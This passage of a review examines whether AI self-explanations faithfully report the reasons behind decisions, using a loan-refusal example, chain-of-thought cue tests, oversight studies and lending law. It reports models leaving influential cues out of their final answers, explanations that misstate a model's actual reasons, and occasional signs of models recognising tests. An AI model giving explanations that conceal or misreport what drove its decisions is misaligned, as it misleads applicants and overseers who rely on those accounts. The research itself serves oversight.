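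Some of the answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the cue. Young ran each question once without a cue and once with each cue, and any change to a prompt can occasionally change a model's answer. This matters most for the first row, because only 650 of 5,976 answers changed with that cue. If the cue made no difference in some of those cases, it was correct to leave it out of the reasoning. Running each version several times would show how often answers change when the prompt stays the same.

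A user may never see the reasoning anyway. Young searched for words related to the cue and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. He calls this suppression, though a word search can't show whether a model concealed the cue or just kept its response short. Either way, an applicant who received only the final letter would not learn about the branch manager's note.

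### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can omit a cue and still be accurate in what it includes. On this view, the cue test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the reasoning failed to mention the cue. They then drew 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention it:

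faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the answer in the cue, c is the number of those that mentioned the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n responses. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. When the cue was an answer hidden in the question's data or marked with black squares, more responses made little difference.

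Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that the model was using the cue all along and often lacked the space to mention it. But the measure rises with k for any model that occasionally mentions the cue. A model that did so in one response out of ten would score over 0.8 at k = 16, although an applicant would receive only one explanation. Their automatic judge also detected mentions poorly, with 36% precision and 31% recall, so the 80% figure is uncertain. When they repeated two of their other tests on reasoning that contained none of the cue's words, the conclusions of those tests held.

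Their distinction is still useful, because a letter that correctly names high debt but omits the manager's note is different from one that invents a debt. But if the note decided the case, omitting it misleads the applicant about what to fix, which is why Dembinsky and colleagues count completeness as part of fidelity.

Cue tests also provide fewer cases to examine if better models stop following cues. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem and quote Anthropic's 2025 admission that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness. The models that Young tested still switched to the cued answer, at average rates ranging from 20% to 45%, but his cues were unusually blunt.

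### Editing the input

Another test makes an ordinary change to the input instead of planting advice. In a 2023 version by Atanasova and colleagues, a helper model inserts words into the input until the answer changes. The new explanation fails if it doesn't mention the inserted words. For example, if adding "recently divorced" to an application turns an approval into a refusal, a new letter that gives only the applicant's debt as the reason fails the test.

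Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the inserted words may have worked indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the input. The model might really have refused because of the debt, which it would have overlooked without the inserted words. The letter would then describe the last step accurately but leave out what led to it. A simple search for the inserted words can also fail a letter that paraphrases them, for example as "a change in your household".

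The edits can be too small. For the applicant with all three faults in the original loan model, correcting income alone never changes the decision, so a test that edits one feature at a time would never check the letter's claim about income. Mayne and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier tests and also warn that automatic edits can produce incoherent inputs, such as medical records that contradict themselves.

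Atanasova and colleagues also built new inputs from the reasons given in explanations. If the reasons are sufficient, the model should give the same answer. This test applies sufficiency to explanations written as sentences, but evaluators must write different rules for each task to turn an explanation into an input. The test flagged up to 14% of explanations on one dataset and up to 40% on another, whereas the word-insertion test showed no such gap between the two datasets. The conversion rules may account for some of the difference.

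### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues avoid both planted cues and artificial edits. They took real records from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and paired each with another record that differed in at most two features. A model answered the question about the first record and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for the second record, once without the explanation and once with it. This is the counterfactual simulation test used with people, except that language models make the predictions. The score is:

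normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers correctly predicted 70 of 100 related decisions without the lender's letters and 79 with them, the letters would have removed 9 of the 30 errors, a normalised gain of 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%.

The experiment covered 7,000 pairs of records and 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Explanations improved prediction for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% when normalised. *Would this change your answer?* found that the apparent value of self-explanations can depend on the judge's strength, but Mayne and colleagues still found that explanations improved prediction when they varied the set of predictors. They also report that *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which included human participants, had positive results.

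This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about behaviour, but weaker evidence that models have special knowledge of their own workings. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across five families the drop was between 1.7 and 4.3 points, so an outside model that knew only the answer could supply roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Readers seem to learn mostly what any capable model would consider relevant to the question. The advantage of a model's own explanations was small but appeared in every family.

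The average also includes some bad failures. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, saying it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, and a reader who believed the explanation would have wrongly predicted that the model would continue again.

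Moral dilemmas had the lowest normalised gain, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. For income predictions, misleading explanations were more common when the paired records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age, where an explanation might conceal a social bias. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant features.

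### Altering the written reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, an evaluator can change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues introduced four ways of doing this in 2023:

| Test | What the evaluator does | Expected result if the answer depends on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | cuts the reasoning short and asks for an answer | the answer changes |
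| Adding a mistake | puts an error into one step and has the model write the rest again | the answer changes |
| Filler | replaces the reasoning with dots | the answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | rewords the first part and has the model write the rest again | the answer stays the same |

Evaluators can also measure how much the probability of the original answer changes. If the lender's model gives a refusal a probability of 0.90 after its own reasoning and 0.55 when dots replace that reasoning, the score is 0.35.

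Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of the reasoning varied considerably between tasks. A model that can answer an easy question without writing anything will give the same answer when dots replace its reasoning. It then fails the filler test even if its reasoning described the right considerations, because the test measures whether the model needed the text, not whether the text is true.

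A model can also pass a faithfulness test by following whatever explanation it is given. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a test in which an evaluator edits an explanation to support another answer, then asks the model the original question in a new session with the edited explanation attached. If the model switches its answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. Suppose the evaluator changes "refuse, because the debt is high" to "approve, because the debt is low", and the lender's model approves. This shows that a statement about debt can change the model's decision, but a model that follows any explanation would pass even if its first refusal had depended on something else.

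Zaman and Srivastava used a more informative design to find out whether reasoning that never mentions a cue can still transmit its influence. Here it is with invented numbers for the branch manager's note:

| Note in the file | Reasoning supplied to the model | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| no | written without the note | 0.30 |
| yes | written without the note | 0.45 |
| no | written with the note | 0.50 |

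The note's direct effect is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, and its indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. In the experiments, reasoning that was written after a professor's suggestion but didn't mention it still made the suggested answer more likely after the suggestion was removed. The reasoning therefore helped cause the answer, but someone reading it couldn't tell that a professor was involved.

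### Consistent or faithful?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests like these measure self-consistency, not faithfulness, because they only compare one output with another. A faithful model should be consistent, but an unfaithful model could be too, if it used one internal process to choose answers and another to write matching explanations. The two versions of the loan program raised the same difficulty because they gave identical scores while looking up different facts.

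Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the tests side by side on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples of each task. These are the shares of explanations that passed for two of the models, on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another:

| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input editing | 65% | 58% |
| Cue insertion | 1% | 100% |
| Early answering | 53% | 0% |
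| Adding a mistake | 58% | 0% |
| Filler | 57% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | 47% | 100% |

GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, mostly ignored what the evaluators inserted, so it passed the tests that reward an unchanged answer and failed those that require a change. Young's acknowledgement rate avoids this problem by counting only the cases in which the cue changed the model's answer. LLaMA 2 7B did no better than chance at the task, so we can learn little from these scores about how a capable model explains itself, but they show that models can pass for very different reasons.

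Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then checks whether the two patterns match. They say it comes closer to the model's workings but still measures self-consistency.

A more direct approach is to intervene on the model itself. Tutek and colleagues (2025) train a model to forget the content of one reasoning step, then ask the question again without any written reasoning. If the answer changes, the model was relying on that content. Zaman and Srivastava found that, for one small model, at least half of the explanations that had failed the cue test passed this one, counting only those the method could assess. The method can't detect a cause that the reasoning never mentions, because there is no step to forget.

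In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do better on one of these measures and checked whether their scores on the others improved too. Training on one of the four alteration tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other, where chance would give 36. Training on the forgetting test improved the other measures more often, in 47 of 55 comparisons, but raised the forgetting score itself by only about 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measures are related, but a developer who improves one can't assume that the others will improve.

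Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. An explanation can meet this definition without showing what happens inside the model, but many users don't need to know that. For example, a loan applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt would change the decision only needs an explanation that reliably answers that question.

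The objection also casts more doubt on passes than on failures. If the lender's letter says that marital status played no part, and changing only that detail reverses the decision in repeated runs, the letter is false regardless of how the model works internally. A pass shows only that the explanation fitted the cases the evaluator tried. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, yet the researchers occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised the test.

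## Explanations as evidence for human oversight

A loan officer who reviews a model's refusals is there to catch the wrong ones. An explanation helps with this only if it is faithful to the model, the officer understands it, the officer can tell a bad reason from a good one, and the officer has the power and time to change the decision. Each condition needs its own kind of evidence:

| Condition | Evidence |
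|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful | direct queries to the model, removal tests, planted cues |
| The overseer understands it | simulation tests, in which people predict the model's outputs |
| The overseer can tell a bad reason from a good one | decision experiments in which some of the advice and some of the explanations are wrong |
| The overseer can act | working records, such as cases per day and decisions overturned |

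A good result in one row is not evidence of a good result in another. For example, AXE, the test by Rawal and colleagues, measures how well the top-ranked features predict the model's output, but it can't show whether a loan officer would object to a refusal based on those features.

Suppose the model wrongly refuses 100 applicants. The explanation is faithful in 90 of these cases, and officers understand it in 80% of those. They then recognise the reason as bad half the time, and when they do, they can act on it 70% of the time. The explanations therefore lead them to correct about 25 of the refusals (100 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7). A perfectly faithful method would raise this to 28, while teaching the officers to recognise 80% of the bad reasons would raise it to 40.

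People often struggle to recognise bad reasons. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from research in medicine that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to an AI's advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. This fits the combined experiments on decisions, in which explanations added very little to the effect of advice alone. Expertise can help. In a study of skin diagnosis described in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, wrong advice did not mislead clinicians, but non-experts trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing.

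Overseers can also do a lot of checking and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents writing code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. A lender therefore can't measure how effective its oversight is by counting the files its officers open or asking how sure they feel. It could instead put some known errors into the files and count how many the officers catch.

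### What American lenders must tell applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give its principal reasons. According to Shanklin and colleagues, legislators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their refusals, and wanted applicants to be able to correct errors and improve their applications.

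The official interpretation from the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer credit, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, but need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

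A lender can't just tick the closest reason on a standard form if it used a different factor. An appendix to Regulation B (reproduced by CustomsMobile) gives the example of a lender that considers references only from banks and similar institutions. Its notice should read "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular confirming that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. In 2025, it withdrew that circular and a later one, along with much of its other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official interpretation did not change. A 2026 rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, but kept the duty to give reasons.

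The law therefore requires faithful reasons but doesn't prescribe a method for finding them. Under the official interpretation, for example, a lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants.

### Picking the principal reasons

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a method for models with interacting features. They worked at Wells Fargo, a large American bank that later filed a patent application for the procedure. It has four steps:

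1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Combine closely related features into factors, such as several measures of late payment.
3. Divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors with Shapley values.
4. Name the factors with the largest contributions.

Their example used simulated data on 50,000 credit card customers and a neural network that predicted the probability of default. The lender refused anyone above 25%. One refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%, and the reference applicant had 1.6%. Nair and colleagues divided the difference in log-odds, which is the logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a probability p:

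| Factor | Contribution | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| length of credit history | 1.925 | 59.4% |
| recent credit inquiries | 1.173 | 36.2% |
| balances | 0.126 | 3.9% |
| use of available credit | 0.018 | 0.5% |
| late payments | 0 | 0% |

A credit inquiry is a lender's check of an applicant's record, made because the applicant asked for credit. The notice would list a short credit history first and credit inquiries second.

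However, most of the difference in this table does not explain why the lender refused the applicant. The two applicants are 3.24 apart in log-odds, but the refused one missed the threshold by only 0.22. Inquiries showed no marked interaction with other features, so removing them alone would probably have cut the probability of default to about 11% and secured approval. The applicant could do this by not applying for other credit for a while, whereas the top reason on the notice would take years to change.

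Nair and colleagues discuss several references, including the nearest point on the boundary between approval and refusal, but in their example they set every feature to its 75th percentile. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the boundary, because a notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it. The regulator's example of people who only just passed also supports a reference close to the boundary.

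*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that contributions can add up to the correct total even if the reference is inappropriate. A factor's contribution also doesn't show which field within that factor to name. A large contribution from revolving credit, for example, could come from a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

The result can also depend on whether features are combined before or after the calculation. For another of Nair and colleagues' applicants, the two balance features contributed 0.028 and −0.201 when calculated separately, for a total of −0.173. When they were treated as one factor, they contributed −0.328.

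### Three notices for one loan applicant

Nair and colleagues say that their method also works on probabilities, so it can be applied directly to the score in the loan model. The table compares three ways of ranking the reasons for refusing the applicant with all three faults:

| Ranking | Low income | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, reference applicant with no faults (score 0.05) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
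| Shapley values, approved applicant with a short history (score 0.20) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Fall in the score when only this fault disappears | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

The approved applicant closest to the threshold scores 0.20. Using that applicant as the reference removes credit history from the notice, which is right because credit history never changes a decision. Under the last row, the notice would instead name only credit history.

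Suppose the lender uses Shapley values but has room for only one reason, and its software breaks the tie in favour of income. The notice reads "low income". This is accurate in that the model scored income, no factor contributed more, and low income alone would have been enough for a refusal. The notice passes the faithfulness tests for retained support but fails those for dependence. An applicant who spends a year finding a better-paid job and changes nothing else will score 1.00 again and be refused again.

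That notice arguably breaks the rule against leaving out a principal reason, since debt contributed just as much. Adding "high debt" would correct the omission, but the applicant could still think that fixing either problem would be enough. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to explain that both must change, so a lender can meet the accuracy requirement and still mislead the applicant about what to do.

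Ranking reasons by the effect of changing one factor isn't a general solution either, although it works better in some cases. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short history and heavy use of credit add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would remove the whole 4. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

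In that model both faults must be present to trigger the penalty, whereas in the loan model either fault is enough. Shanklin and colleagues recognise that ranking by single changes fails in the loan model, but offer no rule that covers both cases. The safest course is to test the named factors together and separately, then tell the applicant which combinations would have changed the decision.

### What European law asks

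The EU's AI Act classifies assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people assigned to oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 26 adds that these people need competence, training, authority and support. The Act covers most of the conditions for oversight, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for explanations or a minimum time for reviewing each case.

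Articles 13 and 14 are for the lender and its officers, while Article 86 is for the applicant. It gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so lenders may argue that it has no practical force until the high-risk rules apply.

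Applicants already have a right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice ruled on the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

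The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

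This is close to asking for a counterfactual explanation. Much still depends on who chooses which changes to report. The lender could truthfully tell the loan applicant that a longer credit history would have made no difference, without mentioning what would have.

### When the provider and the recipient want different things

A lender that expects a complaint has a reason to choose the explanation that is hardest to challenge. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) contrast such adversarial settings with cooperative ones, such as a team debugging its own model, where everyone benefits from the most informative explanation. They argue that post-hoc explanations of single decisions are unsuitable for meeting legal duties in adversarial settings because the provider has too much freedom in producing them.

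The provider chooses the explanation method and its settings, the reference data and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues show on standard datasets how much room this leaves:

- With a common black-box model for German credit data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for another, for a typical person to whom both models gave the same decision.
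- Two models of diabetes agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could give quite different explanations of a prediction they shared.
- On breast cancer data, SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same type of model trained on random labels.

A provider can choose an explanation that serves its own interests without lying. Suppose the loan applicant's high debt is on a credit card from the same lender, which earns interest on it. The lender would rather the applicant didn't pay it off, so it gives low income as the reason for the refusal. An examiner who tests whether low income was sufficient will find that it was. Providers can also manipulate explanations to hide a model's use of a protected attribute, such as race or sex.

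Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner should test the model directly. To check whether the explanations match the model, the examiner must be able to query it, and an examiner who can query it no longer needs the provider's explanations. The examiner can instead run the model on independently chosen data and compare, for example, the approval rates of men and women, either overall or only among those who would have repaid. Some of these tests may resemble explanation methods, but Bordt and colleagues stress that the examiner designs and runs them.

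The argument is strong where an examiner can query the model. For the loan model, eight queries would cover every possible input. But a model with fifty yes-or-no features has more than a quadrillion possible inputs, so the examiner needs some idea of where to look, and attributions the examiner has computed could help with that. The refused applicant usually can't query the model at all, so the lender's explanation may be the only one available.

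Bordt and colleagues also argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so nobody can show that one reasonable explanation is more correct than another. This is too strong when an explanation makes a definite claim. "You would have been approved with a higher income alone" is false for the loan applicant, whichever method produced it. A regulator could reduce the lender's freedom by specifying the claim, the method and the reference in advance, but the lender could still choose, among equally accurate models, the one whose explanations look most innocent.

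### How far to rely on explanations

Some researchers would avoid the problem by not using black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong for some inputs, since one that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. She also argues that when the data consist of meaningful features, such as those in a credit file, interpretable models are not generally less accurate. She cites a short list of rules based on age, sex and earlier offences, which predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use.

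This gives a lender with tabular data a good reason to try a readable model first and to require evidence that a black box does better. Readable models still need tests with people, who made poor use of a pricing model when they could see all eight of its coefficients. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

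In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that present methods can justify a decision about an individual patient. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model but not what about that part mattered, so doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thoroughly validating a system's performance instead, including on patients from other hospitals, much as doctors rely on trials of drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

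Validation measures how often the model is wrong and for whom, which explanations can't do. But an applicant can't use a 95% accuracy figure to check whether the lender recorded the right income. Validation results also become outdated if the model or the cases change.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Oversight rules may make matters worse, because they make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame for its errors to the officials who use it. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm. For the lender, this would mean testing its loan officers on known errors before relying on them as a safeguard.

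Other researchers value explanations for narrower purposes. Bordt and colleagues accept them for debugging and scientific discovery, where an engineer can follow up a suspicious heatmap with further tests and loses little if it was misleading. Wachter and colleagues also value them for contesting decisions, for example when a lender has recorded the wrong income. In both cases someone can check the explanation against other evidence, which is much safer than treating it as proof that a decision was sound.

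### A failing AI and 48 physicians

An experiment on heart sounds gives some support to Green's doubts about human oversight. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. Final-year medical students, whom the study counted as physicians, made up 37.5% of the group. The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and 0% on the next three sets of ten.

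Half of the physicians saw the AI's advice before they listened. The others had to give their own answer first and could then revise it. Answering first had improved reliance in earlier studies, so Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help.

Average accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Physicians did better than the AI once it had begun to fail, so they corrected some of its errors. But from the second block on, they were less accurate with its advice than the group that answered first was without it. The accuracy of the unaided answers did not decline significantly, so the recordings had probably not become harder.

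Committing to an answer before seeing the advice didn't help physicians. In the last block, those who answered first scored 52.1%, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the advice first. The physicians who answered first had also lost confidence in their unaided answers, even though those answers were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the reported 96% accuracy may have led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer validation results to explanations, but here a validation result could have made a later failure harder to notice.

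Only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned the decline without prompting, and 37.5% did when asked whether the system had changed. In the last block, the sound and its picture came from different recordings, which should have been a further warning.

The experiment tested the timing of advice, not explanations, so it can't show whether an explanation would have exposed the failure. Schlicker and colleagues propose explanations and signs of uncertainty as possible remedies but tested neither. The decline was also faster and more extreme than most real failures and always came in the same order, and the physicians worked in a laboratory with little other information about the patient. A slower decline might be even harder to notice, but physicians who can examine the patient would have more evidence against a wrong answer.

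A hospital could detect such a failure without relying on any one physician's impression if software recorded physicians' first answers and raised an alarm when they disagreed with the AI more often. Suppose a physician working alone diagnoses 80% of recordings correctly and makes errors independently of the AI. The two would disagree on about 26% of recordings when the AI is 90% accurate, 50% when it is 50% accurate, and 80% when it is always wrong. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for monitoring, since they see many more cases than one physician does.

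### What an overseer should ask to see

The person responsible for oversight may be a manager, an auditor or a regulator. Before accepting explanations as part of a safeguard, that person should ask for:

1. The claim. Does the explanation identify factors that were enough for the decision, factors that would have changed it, or shares of a difference from some reference? Who chose the method and the reference, and did they choose before seeing the results?
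2. Access to the model. The overseer should be able to change inputs and see the new output. For a protected attribute, this means changing the attribute on realistic applications and also comparing results across groups, since another feature may stand in for it.
3. Faithfulness results for this model and this kind of case, with a random explanation for comparison and at least one planted cue.
4. Results from the people who will do the job. How many known errors did they catch with the advice alone, and how many with the explanation as well? The test should include explanations that are wrong and cases in which a faithful explanation reveals a bad reason.
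5. Recent performance. The overseer needs accuracy on current cases where the outcome is known, rates of disagreement between people and the model, and a rule for when to stop using it.
6. Working conditions. How many cases does each officer review in a day, how often do officers overturn the model, and what happens when they do? If a careful review takes 20 minutes and an officer has 60 refusals to review in an eight-hour day, there is time for 24 of them.
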